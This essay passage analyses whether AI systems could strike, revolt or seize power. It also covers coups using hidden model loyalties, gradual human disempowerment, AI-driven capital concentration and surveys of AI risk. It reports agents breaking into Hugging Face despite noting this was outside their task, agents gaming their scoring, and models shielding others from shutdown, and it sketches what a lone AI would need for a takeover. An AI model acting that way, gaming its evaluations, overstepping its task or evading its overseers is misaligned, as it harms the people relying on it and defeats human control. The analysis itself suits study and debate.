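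A reviewer in The New York Review of Books accepts that Skocpol's later book on the subject identifies major causes but finds its claims too deterministic. The reviewer argues that Skocpol neglects cultural traditions, political movements and individual leaders, which may decide what people do when several outcomes are possible. If the reviewer is right, an AI very good at persuasion could matter even in a country whose institutions were only moderately weak.

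Charles Tilly, another American sociologist, defined a revolutionary situation in *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978) as one in which rival groups claim to govern the same country, a significant part of the population supports the challengers, and the government can't or won't suppress them. A lockout at one depot would not meet this definition, but it might become the start of a revolutionary situation if drivers, suppliers and local police across the region began to take orders from the agents and ignore the government's.

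Soldiers are often reluctant to fire on human crowds. In February 1917, for example, many soldiers in Petrograd refused to go on shooting at people much like their own families. Soldiers ordered to cut the power to a data centre would have less reason to hesitate, so AI rebels would need human allies to make it politically difficult to switch them off. They would also need people to maintain their hardware. Some people might help because they opposed capitalism, some for money, and some without knowing whom they were helping.

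The states that host most of the world's computers still have working armies and tax offices, so they are not weak in Skocpol's sense, but they are poorly prepared. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that governments have no common framework for responding to a loss of control, and that experts disagree about the best warning signs. Detection depends on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers, with little independent checking. A government that notices a problem late is much better off than one whose army won't obey it, but the delay could still give an uprising time to grow. Rivalry between states could lengthen the delay if a government hesitated to switch off systems it thought it needed against another country.

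### Could AI systems go on strike instead?

Striking requires much less than seizing power. Strikers only have to stop working, and they can win if the employer would lose more by holding out than by giving in. People who seize power have to keep the lorries, hospitals and power stations running themselves. AI systems could therefore be able to strike effectively long before they could govern.

The main weakness of AI systems on strike is that employers can often replace them quickly. A firm whose model refuses to work can go back to an earlier version or buy a competitor's model, and the developer can retrain the one that refused. By comparison, after President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking American air traffic controllers in 1981, the government needed years to rebuild the workforce. Human strikers can also live on savings or union funds, whereas an agent on strike still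 runs on computers that its employer or a supplier controls.

The strength of a strike depends largely on how long the firm takes to replace the model. If the logistics firm loses £200,000 a day, a refusal costs it £600,000 when it can change models in three days. If it has built its whole business around one model and needs 60 days, the cost rises to £12 million, which gives it much more reason to bargain. Replacement would take longest if every available model refused for the same reason and the firm no longer employed anyone who could dispatch a lorry. Some models protected other agents from shutdown in tests, so they might also refuse to take a striking agent's place, but the researchers didn't test that. Several developers now sell models of similar ability, so most firms could probably find a replacement before a strike did them lasting harm.

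### Something to put in capitalism's place

If the rebels won and abolished private ownership of depots, mines and factories, somebody would still have to decide what to produce and how. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not do this rationally. He reasoned that if the state owns all machinery and materials, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Without prices, planners can't tell which way of making something uses up the least of what other people need.

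For example, a builder could make a warehouse with 10 tonnes of steel and 500 hours of labour, or with 4 tonnes and 900 hours. If labour costs £10 an hour and steel costs £600 a tonne, the design with more steel costs £11,000 and the other costs £11,400. If other industries need more steel and the price rises to £800, the costs become £13,000 and £12,200. The builder now chooses the design with less steel, which leaves more steel for the other industries. Without a price for steel, planners would have no common unit in which to compare steel with labour.

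Friedrich Hayek, who had worked with Mises in Vienna, focused more on knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people, such as a shipper who knows that a steamer is about to sail half empty. Much of this knowledge is so local and short-lived that it is no longer useful by the time it reaches a central office. A market lets people respond to facts they don't know. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to find out why it is scarce.

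Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, replied to Mises in the 1930s that planners could find prices by trial and error. In his system, people would still choose their own jobs and spend their wages as they liked. A planning board would announce prices for machinery and materials. Managers of state firms would have to produce at the lowest possible cost and expand output until the cost of one more unit equalled its price. The board would raise the price of steel if managers wanted 120 tonnes and the mills offered 100, and lower it if unsold steel piled up. In a 1967 essay, Lange added that a computer could now solve the equations for these prices in less than a second.

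He was too optimistic about the computing. Cosma Shalizi, an American statistician, points out that with standard methods, the computation needed to solve a planning problem grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5. Ten times as many products would therefore take about 3,000 times as much computation. Shortcuts exist when most products have little to do with one another, and computers have improved enormously, but a detailed plan would need separate figures for each product at each place and time.

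AI might do more to answer Hayek. An agent in every port could report the half-empty steamer at once, and other agents could redirect cargo to it within seconds. Soviet factory managers understated what they could produce in order to get easier targets, a problem that honest agents would solve. But agents may try to outwit whatever scores them, as the Hugging Face agents did, so a planning board that rewarded AI managers for meeting targets might get equally misleading reports.

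Some of the knowledge planners need doesn't exist in advance. Often nobody can know whether people want a new product until someone makes it and customers choose whether to buy it. AI planners could test thousands of products and keep making the ones customers bought, but that would recreate much of a market. Walmart and Amazon, which people who favour planning sometimes cite because they plan huge operations internally, can use market prices to compare their costs, while a planner for the whole economy could not.

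AI therefore weakens the argument of Mises and Hayek without refuting it, and no AI system has yet planned anything close to a national economy. But the argument applies only to rebels who abolish markets in machinery and materials. An economy of worker-owned firms, such as haulage firms owned by their drivers, would eliminate most wage labour but still have prices, because the firms would buy their own equipment and compete for customers. AI systems that relied on property among themselves might prefer such an economy, or might not want to abolish private ownership at all.

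### Why one strong AI would need less

These five conditions for a successful uprising are not independent, so multiplying their individual probabilities would underestimate the chance of meeting them all. Among copies of one model, a shared aim makes joint action much more likely, and machines that could supply their own power and repairs could probably also run an economy. If each condition had a one-in-five chance and all were independent, the chance of success would be 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If a shared aim guaranteed joint action, and sufficient resources guaranteed a workable order, only three independent conditions would remain and the chance would be one in 125.

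The strength of the state is probably the most independent condition, because it depends heavily on wars, debts and political quarrels that may have nothing to do with AI. It also affects how much the rebels need, since a force too weak to defeat a healthy government might defeat a failing one.

A single, very capable AI would not have to meet some of these conditions. It would not have to agree on an aim with anyone, wait for others to move first or worry about free riders. Like the participant in Olson's theory who has reason to act alone, it would gain enough from success to justify doing all the work and taking all the risk itself. It would still need electricity, repairs and a way to deal with the people who could switch it off. It would need a new economic order only if it wanted an economy with people in it. Many weaker AIs would have to meet all five conditions, and each additional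 participant would give people another chance to discover the plan.

One AI acting alone, though, would be attempting a takeover rather than an uprising, and it might keep private ownership if that suited its goal. The easier it is for an AI to succeed alone, the less its success needs to be connected to capitalism.

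## How could AI reshape economic and political power without wanting anything?

AI could change who holds power even if no AI system had a goal of its own. People could use it to seize power. Institutions could also come to need people so little that they stop serving them, even if nobody planned it.

### Rulers who need nobody

In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, chancellor of Germany. The unions called a general strike, which stopped the trains and cut off much of the city's water and electricity. Ministry officials ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and he gave up within five days.

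Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could make such refusals useless. If AI systems ran the power stations, staffed the ministries and did much of the fighting, a small group could take over a country without persuading many people to cooperate.

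The danger depends partly on whom the systems obey. A head of state could insist that the army's robots and the ministries' AI agents follow his personal orders, even illegal ones. Someone at an AI developer could instead train a hidden loyalty into a model. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. An army might then buy a system that had passed every test but would change sides during a coup.

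The danger also grows if only a few people have access to the most capable AI. The head of an AI company could set thousands of copies of it to work on hacking, weapons design and political strategy while everyone else, including the government, was still using older models. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties and to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. They also want several independent bodies to have access to the strongest systems.

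AI could help plotters stage a coup even though robots are still a long way from replacing soldiers. Coups have often succeeded with only a few loyal units, because the rest of the army waited to see who would win. Plotters would need AI mainly for work that people might refuse to do. In Germany's Kapp Putsch of 1920, that included work at the ministries and the central bank, and office work is easier to automate than street fighting.

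Competition between developers also offers some protection, because a plotter's AI would face rival models of similar ability. This helps against a group with exclusive access, but much less against a head of state who controls all the government's systems or a hidden loyalty in a model the army already uses.

The AI itself would also be a risk to the plotters. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that they would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use humans to control it at the same time. If it was misaligned, they would have made an AI takeover much easier. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but people who attempt coups usually aren't careful.

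### A tool for any side

This mechanism doesn't favour any particular economic programme. A company could use agents to keep running during a strike, and a government could use them to find out who was organising it. A revolutionary party could use them to run ministries whose staff had walked out, an option the Bolsheviks didn't have in 1917. A party that wanted to reform capitalism could use them to draft a tax bill and answer objections to it.

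Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, examine who would gain most from AI agents. They compare running many agents to directing a workforce, which until now only people with money or authority could do. Wealthy groups could use many agents to flood public consultations or produce personalised propaganda. But if good agents were widely available, citizens' groups could use them to write policy proposals and manage campaigns.

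Suppose a tenants' union can afford 100 agents and a property company can afford 10,000. The company's advantage is probably smaller than a hundred to one, because returns can diminish sharply when agents are very alike, as Sharp and colleagues note. The union's first few agents may read the housing law and find a deadline it would otherwise have missed, while the company's last thousand may mostly repeat the others' work.

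AI could help an anti-capitalist movement while making it dependent on capitalist suppliers. A poorer movement would probably rent its agents from a company that could raise the price, change the model or close the account. It could instead download a model whose developer had released the weights, but it would still need computers and people who knew how to run it.

### Who owns the replacement?

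Much of this depends on money, and AI may also change who has it. In IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world*, Harvard economist Richard Freeman imagines a robot that can do your job and earn your pay. If you own the robot, you keep the income without having to work for it, but if someone else owns it, they get the income and you have to look for another job, probably one that pays less.

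The experiment assumes that the robot keeps earning what you earned. Suppose a dispatcher on £30,000 a year bought the agent that replaced her. Other firms could soon rent similar agents for much less than that, so hers would earn no more than theirs. She would be safer with a small share in many companies, including those that own the data centres.

Freeman recommends spreading ownership through pension funds and shares, but he expects the greatest benefit from employees owning part of the firm they work for. He cites evidence that such firms perform better than average. However, employees who keep their savings in their employer's shares can lose their savings and their job at the same time. Freeman also wonders in passing whether the robots of the world might unite, and doubts that it would do people much good.

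### How much of the economy could go to capital?

Owners of capital (machines, buildings, software and other productive assets) have historically received 20% to 40% of income in rich countries. Whether AI would raise this share depends largely on how easily firms can replace labour with capital. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2.

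Suppose output per worker is £30,000 a year, with £20,000 going to wages and £10,000 to the owners of capital. Capital per worker then grows sixteenfold. In the standard model with a constant σ,

capital income ÷ wages = 0.5 × 16^((σ − 1)/σ)

where 0.5 is the ratio at the start.

| Per worker | At the start | After, if σ = 0.5 | After, if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | £30,000 | £43,600 | £120,000 |
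| Wages | £20,000 | £42,300 | £40,000 |
| Capital income | £10,000 | £1,300 | £80,000 |
| Capital's share | 33% | 3% | 67% |

When σ is 0.5, machines are of little use without people to work them. Owners with sixteen times as many machines compete for the same workers, so wages rise and the owners earn less in total than before. When σ is 2, the machines remain useful as their number grows, and the owners' income rises eightfold.

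Most studies of past data put σ below 1. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) therefore reject the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that the accumulation of capital has tended to increase inequality in the past. But they think he will be right about the future, because sufficiently advanced AI and robots could do the work that machines now need people for. Capital's share of income would then rise towards 100%.

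Labour's share can fall without wages falling. In the last column of the table, the share drops from 67% to 33% while wages double. But wages do fall when a machine can do the whole job cheaply. If an agent can do a £20,000 job for £2,000, no firm will pay a person much more than £2,000 to do it, and the worker will have to find work that machines do less well.

Even if wages held up, incomes could become far less equal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

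Trammell and Patel expect the real figure to be higher, because some assets would gain more than others. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots. Company shares would gain much more, but 42% of Americans own none. Small investors also have little access to private companies, whose share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The rich also tend to save more, so their lead would keep growing. They conclude that only a global, steeply progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became far more generous.

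Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that capital's share may rise but doubts that it would approach 100%. For that to happen, either machines would have to substitute perfectly for people in every task, or capital would have to grow forever because investing in more of it always paid. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet by making existing machines obsolete.

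Suppose savers want a 4% return on a £100,000 robot. If the robot loses 10% of its value a year, it must earn £14,000 a year to be worth buying. If better models cut its value by 40% a year, it must earn £44,000, so investors will stop adding robots much sooner. Albrecht thinks capital's share might settle at 60% or 70%.

He also warns that taxing capital could hurt workers as long as production still needs them. In the table's last column, wages doubled only because there was more capital, so a tax that prevented the investment would have prevented the rise. But a government could pay the proceeds to workers, who might still be better off if investment fell only a little.

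Albrecht seems right to object to the 100% figure, which requires extreme assumptions. But a 70% share would still be far outside the historical range, and concentrated wealth usually brings political influence with it. Reforms such as a capital tax or wider share ownership would need enough political support to pass before the largest owners could block them.

### Would displaced people revolt?

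People made poorer by AI would have a much clearer motive for an uprising than any AI system has shown so far. The usual precedent is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s to protect their wages and trades rather than to abolish capitalism. The army suppressed them. An opinion piece in The Conversation suggests that displaced lawyers, managers and journalists would do better because they would be well organised, well connected and inclined to blame the economic system instead of the machines.

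So far, many people want politicians to act on AI, but few do much about it themselves. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. In the group that read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign an online petition on the subject, but only about 3% did.

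Battiston and colleagues showed some people a fictitious politician's statement about AI. A pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, but the statements overall made people less willing to sign a petition. Most signers chose a moderate petition that called for both promoting AI and protecting workers.

Fear that AI will destroy jobs may make people withdraw from politics. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* summarises a 2026 study by Granulo, Raff and Fuchs. In data from 38 European countries, people who thought AI destroyed jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less politically active. In experiments in Britain and the United States, people who read that AI would replace human labour expressed less trust in democratic institutions, and less willingness to take part in politics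 about AI, than people who read that it would create jobs. Although distrust of institutions can contribute to a revolt, withdrawal from politics makes one less likely.

Evidence on voting is mixed. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. He found no significant relationship between expecting AI to replace one's own job and intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party. In Britain, people who more strongly expected to be replaced were somewhat more supportive of redistribution, but only among some groups of workers. The survey can't show whether that expectation changed their views. Jacobs works partly for Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

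Many people who expected AI to replace them were not pessimistic about their industry. Of those who expected to be replaced and valued their jobs mainly for the sense of purpose, 44% thought AI would increase the work available in their field. This may be why the fear of being replaced has so little political effect. People who expected AI to harm their whole industry had much more negative views of AI's political impact.

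Lall (2025), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that exposure to AI is more likely to weaken support for redistribution, because highly exposed workers tend to expect AI to raise their earnings. By contrast, *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* finds more support for radical right parties in exposed occupations across 26 European countries. Its surveys ended before ChatGPT's release, so they can't reflect people's experience of current AI. "Exposed" means only that AI could do some of a job's tasks, and Brookings warns against reading its map of exposure in American states as a forecast of job losses or votes.

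All these studies describe a period when few people had lost their jobs to AI. In his interview with Gilson, Hall describes what he calls "jobless prosperity", in which AI causes mass layoffs while the economy booms. In a recession most people suffer together, but here the unemployed would watch investors get richer, and Hall expects this to produce strongly populist policies. Average attitudes could also be a poor predictor of how people would act then, because in Granovetter's model one person can determine whether a crowd of 100 stays quiet or riots.

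Income support might not be enough to prevent unrest. In a survey by Jacobs, 20% of workers said they would stay in their jobs even if someone offered them 120% of their salary to leave. That share was almost the same among low and high earners. Some who would stay may have distrusted the offer, but many people evidently get something from work that a payment wouldn't replace.

A revolt by people displaced by AI therefore looks more likely than one by AI itself, at least for the next several years. People keep their grievances after a conversation ends, can survive without a data centre, and have revolted many times before. But the evidence suggests that most would vote, complain or give up on politics first.

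Displaced workers would also have less power than the strikers of 1920, who defeated the Kapp Putsch because Berlin needed their work. Once AI does a group's work, that group can no longer strike, though it can still vote, riot or sabotage data centres. Workers have the most bargaining power before automation, when fewer of them have a reason to use it.

### Losing influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people to function. AI could remove that dependence, and with it people's bargaining power, even if every system did exactly what its user asked.

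Firms have to pay workers because they need them, and workers influence what firms produce by choosing what to buy. If AI did most of the work, firms would pay less in wages. They would sell more to other firms buying chips, electricity and machinery, and less to people buying food and homes.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. Suppose a state gets £60 of every £100 in revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending, and £40 from companies. A tax strike by the public could bring it down. If AI shifts those figures to £10 and £90, the state can more easily ignore the public than the companies that run the AI. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments often depend less on their citizens and give them less say.

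Culture also depends on people, who create songs, customs and beliefs and pass them on. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out with them. AI systems can produce huge quantities of stories, news and companionship, and the output that holds attention will spread, whether or not it does people any good. Sharp and colleagues similarly worry that automated political campaigning may come to shape what counts as the will of the public.

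Each change could make the others worse. Companies that earned more from AI could spend more on lobbying, and the resulting laws could let AI take over more official decisions. As people got used to this, they might start to see human judgement as slow or even irresponsible. At the logistics firm, every step would look sensible. The firm would stop hiring dispatchers, the regulator would start using agents to inspect the firm's agents, and the local paper would use another agent to report on the inspections. After ten years, there might be nobody in the region who knows how to challenge a decision about where food is sent.

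A change like this could end capitalism without anyone opposing it. If AI did nearly all the work, shareholders might still own the depots and collect dividends, but wage labour, one of capitalism's defining features, would have almost disappeared. The workers, whom Marx expected to take possession of the surplus, might get none of it.

### Could people stop the drift?

People would still own the AI systems and could tell them to stop. If the systems were aligned, they would also warn owners who were losing control, which addresses the worry that people would fail to notice. But a warning may not be enough if acting on it is expensive. Suppose the logistics firm could make the region's food supply safer by rehiring dispatchers for £500,000 a year. The firm would bear the whole cost while everyone in the region shared the benefit, and a rival that didn't rehire could offer lower prices.

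Governments exist partly to solve such problems, and could require every firm to keep enough human dispatchers, much as they already make banks hold capital against losses. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a government which depended on AI companies for revenue might not want to impose such a rule. The rule would therefore work best if governments acted early.

Critics can also point to people who have influence although nobody depends on their work. Pensioners do very well in most democracies. Norway has vast oil revenues and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Both examples suggest that good institutions can outlast the need for people's labour. But the Norwegian state still relies on Norwegians to staff it, and working people support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves.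 No country has yet reached the point of needing almost nobody's work, so whether democracy would survive there is untested.

The theory also leaves it unclear who would gain the power that most people lost. If AI systems have no goals of their own and people own them, the owners seem to gain it. That would be oligarchy, which is bad for most people but familiar. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition could constrain even the owners, because any who spent profits on something other than growth would fall behind those who reinvested everything. Trammell and Patel similarly expect that nearly all wealth would eventually belong to whoever saved most and invested for the highest long-run return. But those owners could still choose to spend their money, so this constraint falls far short of all humans losing control.

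There is still little evidence of how far any of this has gone. Sharp and colleagues report that studies of whole economies find employment relatively stable, while some studies of exposed industries find less hiring for junior roles. Most of that research predates AI agents. These findings fit the first step of Kulveit's story, but they would also fit an ordinary change in the kinds of jobs people do.

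### An AI trained to refuse

Anthropic already has a policy of training its AI to refuse to help with coups. In its constitution for Claude, the company asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to.

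To judge legitimacy, the model should consider whether people are gaining power through methods widely regarded as fair, such as winning elections or making better products, or through fraud and coercion. It should also consider whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things the constitution prohibits in all circumstances.

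A model that did this reliably would restore some of the protection that automation removes, since a ministry's agents would ignore a coup leader's orders as officials ignored Kapp's. But trained refusals are not that reliable. Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task, but carried on. Plotters could also divide the work so that no agent saw the whole plan. One agent would book lorries, another update the guard rota, and a third draft a curfew notice.

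Making a model quicker to refuse would create a different problem, because coups are rare and most refusals could be mistakes. Suppose a government's agents receive 100,000 unusual orders, of which 100 are part of an illegitimate seizure of power. If the agents refuse 95% of the illegitimate orders and 1% of the others, they will refuse 95 illegitimate orders and 999 legitimate ones, so about nine in ten refusals will be mistakes. Some could be serious, for example if dispatch agents refused to divert food to a flooded town because the emergency decree looked like a power grab.

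Such training also gives the model a nonpartisan political disposition to favour reform over uprising, whichever side is rising up. Claude should help a party campaign to nationalise haulage, but it should not help the party's militants seize the depots by force. It should also refuse to help generals overthrow the government to prevent nationalisation.

That will seem reasonable to most people in a democracy. In a dictatorship, the opposition may have no legal way to change anything, so a model that refused to help with any illegal act would protect the dictator. Under the constitution, the model considers legitimacy as well as law, which partly avoids this problem, but it then has to decide which governments and which rebels are legitimate. During the Kapp Putsch of 1920, German officials and soldiers each made that decision for themselves, and some sided with Kapp. Copies of one model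 would mostly decide the same way, so a mistake in training could put nearly all of them on the wrong side.

Anthropic wrote this disposition and can rewrite it. Hall tells Gilson that a document a company can change whenever it wants is not an effective safeguard, and argues that AI needs something like the separation of powers. The outside checks that Davidson and his co-authors propose would help, because auditors could test whether a new version of the model still refused. For now, Anthropic would also need its staff's help to remove the refusal, and some of them would probably object. That protection will weaken as AI does more of the company's research.

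## Why is the scenario usually treated as fiction rather than forecast?

Many AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance that advanced AI will permanently disempower humanity, but few expect a robot uprising. The uprising is one specific story of how people could lose control, and most of its details come from plays, novels and films.

### Machines without ambition

In one of the earliest well-known accounts of machines taking over, the machines don't revolt. Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, wrote it as a letter headed "Darwin Among the Machines", which a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed in June 1863. In the letter, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life that is developing far faster than animals or plants. In his account, people keep the machines that serve them best, and this takes the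 place of natural selection.

Butler expected machines to become supreme without wanting to. He imagined them in perpetual calm, free of ambition and greed, with human slaves to feed and repair them. People would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and machines would probably treat people well because they would need human help to reproduce. This outcome is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. Butler then called for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

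Butler's letter is partly a joke, but he kept working on the idea. *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country where people fought a civil war over machinery and then destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years. In both works, humans rise up against machines.

### The robots go back to work

The Czech writer Karel Čapek turned the idea into a story about labour in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920 and published in English in 1923. In the story, an island factory makes artificial workers without any human quality that doesn't help with work. A robot costs $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and replaces two and a half people. It costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, so manufacturers must buy robots or go out of business. Harry Domin, the general manager, accepts that every worker in the world will become unemployed, but promises that goods will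 then be almost free and nobody will be poor.

Ten years later, American workers have revolted and smashed robots. People gave other robots guns to use against the rebels, and governments then turned robots into soldiers. Women have stopped having children. Universities want the company to make fewer robots, but its shareholders refuse, and governments want more for their armies. So the first uprising in the play is by displaced workers, and they lose partly because their rulers no longer need human soldiers.

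The robots revolt after a scientist secretly alters a few hundred of them at the request of Domin's wife, Helena, who hoped that robots would hate people less if they were more human. One altered robot, Radius, refuses to work and tells her that he wants to be "master over people", but doesn't ask for wages. The robots seize weapons, ships and telegraphs, and issue a manifesto ordering robots everywhere to kill all humans but save the factories, railways and mines, and "Then return to work. Work must not be stopped." A plot summary, Seton Hill University's *RUR*, gives the line as "Work must not cease!", so the order doesn't depend on one translation.

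The robots obey it. They spare one man, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands, and they tell him he will now build for them. A year later they have dug up a billion tons of coal and are running nine million spindles. They have run out of room for what they make, and there are no people left to use it.

This uprising does end capitalism, because no owners or wage earners are left. But the passages of the manifesto that Domin reads aloud don't mention property. In them, the robots condemn humans as inferior parasites. The robots also keep doing the endless work that human rebels would have wanted to escape. The play's anger at capitalism comes mostly from a human, Alquist, who says the shareholders' dividends are ruining mankind. The business manager, Busman, replies that demand controls how many robots they make.

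Busman also proposes trading with the robots, as Salib and Goldstein would recommend. The robots can't make more of themselves without a secret formula, so he wants to exchange it for safe passage. He also suggests shelling the factory once the humans are at sea, which shows why a machine might distrust such an offer. The trade fails because Helena burned the formula that morning.

### Machines that run the economy

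Isaac Asimov, an American science fiction writer, disliked stories in which robots turn on their makers. In his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines plan the world's production. Small errors appear, such as a steel surplus and a delayed canal, and an investigation finds that they are deliberate. The Machines must not let humanity come to harm, and they have concluded that losing their guidance would harm it. They therefore arrange minor business setbacks that ease their opponents out of influential jobs.

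By the end, the Machines control the future without having broken a law or used violence, so few people would call this AI takeover an uprising. A character remarks that the old quarrel between Adam Smith and Karl Marx no longer matters, because both systems had to adapt and ended up in nearly the same place.

*The Second Renaissance*, a two-part animated film from 2003 that tells the history behind *The Matrix*, combines a revolt with competition in trade. After a robot kills the owner who planned to scrap it, people turn on the machines, which retreat to a territory of their own. There the machines prosper under capitalism by making better and cheaper products, while human economies decline. The machines twice apply to join the United Nations, which refuses them. Human governments respond to the competition with a blockade and then with bombs, and they lose the war that follows.

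### What the revolt story takes for granted

The standard plot assumes that machines resent their treatment, think of themselves as one group and want to be free. It also assumes they will fight in the open, which gives people a chance to fight back. Critics usually object that these assumptions come from human history. People evolved in groups where status mattered and where anger discouraged others from cheating them, but nobody has shown that intelligence produces these feelings. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that stories of AI tyrants project the psychology of domineering men onto intelligence.

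Čapek's characters seem to have noticed the assumption about identity. After the revolt begins, Domin plans to open a factory in every country and make "National Robots" of different colours and languages, so that robots from different factories will hate one another. Employers have divided human workforces in much the same way. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that copies of a language model might not need a common identity to act together, and they might also be harder to divide.

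The criticism gives good reason to doubt the story, but less reason to dismiss the danger. Machines that feel no resentment may still seek control because it is useful for some other goal, and they may become supreme without any wish for freedom, as Butler's machines do. A capable system that did mean to seize power would also have good reason to avoid an open battle until it was confident of winning. Removing these assumptions mostly makes the outcome less like a rebellion, but people could still lose control.

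Language models also complicate the criticism, since they can imitate resentment without having evolved it.

### Are people really afraid of capitalism?

Ted Chiang, an American science fiction writer, thinks people's fear of AI has more to do with how companies will use technology against them than with the machines themselves. In a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, excerpted in downes.ca's *Ted Chiang*, he said that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He asked how much anyone would fear a new technology in a world run like Denmark, with universal health care and generous support for people who lost their jobs.

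This explains why a dispatcher in a country with good unemployment insurance has less to fear from an agent that can do her job. It also fits *R.U.R.*, where the robots become dangerous because shareholders want dividends and governments want armies. In a 2017 essay, Chiang compared the machine that destroys the world in pursuit of a trivial goal to a company that cares only about growth. He suggested that technology executives found such a machine easy to imagine because they already ran companies that behaved like it.

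But explaining why people fear something doesn't show that it is safe. Someone may fear a bridge because they distrust the contractor, and the bridge may still be cracked. A Danish ministry that trained its dispatch agents with a badly chosen reward could end up with the same misaligned agents as a private haulage firm. The ministry might face less commercial pressure to deploy them quickly, so capitalism could well affect the size of the risk, but the technical problem would exist in both cases.

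Chiang also addresses the risk itself. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* summarises an essay in which he doubts that programs could keep designing better versions of themselves. If he is right, a sudden takeover by one system is less likely. That conclusion depends on how AI research works and is independent of his views on capitalism.

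### What the surveys ask

Researchers who try to estimate the danger usually ask about an outcome and leave open how it comes about. For the best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), Katja Grace and her colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked three similar questions about the danger, each to a different group. The first was how likely it was that future progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

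| Question | Number who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the question, 41% to 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more.

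Headlines reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, which prompted a critical article in Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The headlines left out half of the survey question, which also covered people surviving but permanently losing control of their future.

Researchers asked only about losing control of AI gave a higher median probability of catastrophe than those asked about AI advances in general. Loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. No individual contradicted themselves, because each researcher saw only one version of the question, but the answers clearly depend on what the wording brings to mind. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a study of college graduates whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million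 depending on how they were asked.

Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports responses to nearly the same question from an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are probably more worried than most. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, so self-selection could also have skewed their results in either direction.

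People with a good record of predicting events tend to give lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how to improve predictions, held a tournament on threats to humanity and asked participants for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The two groups debated for months and hardly changed each other's minds.

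The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts several times a year. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the panel's median expert thinks that by 2040 AI will be comparable to a "technology of the century". This forecast implies great economic change but does not cover a revolt.

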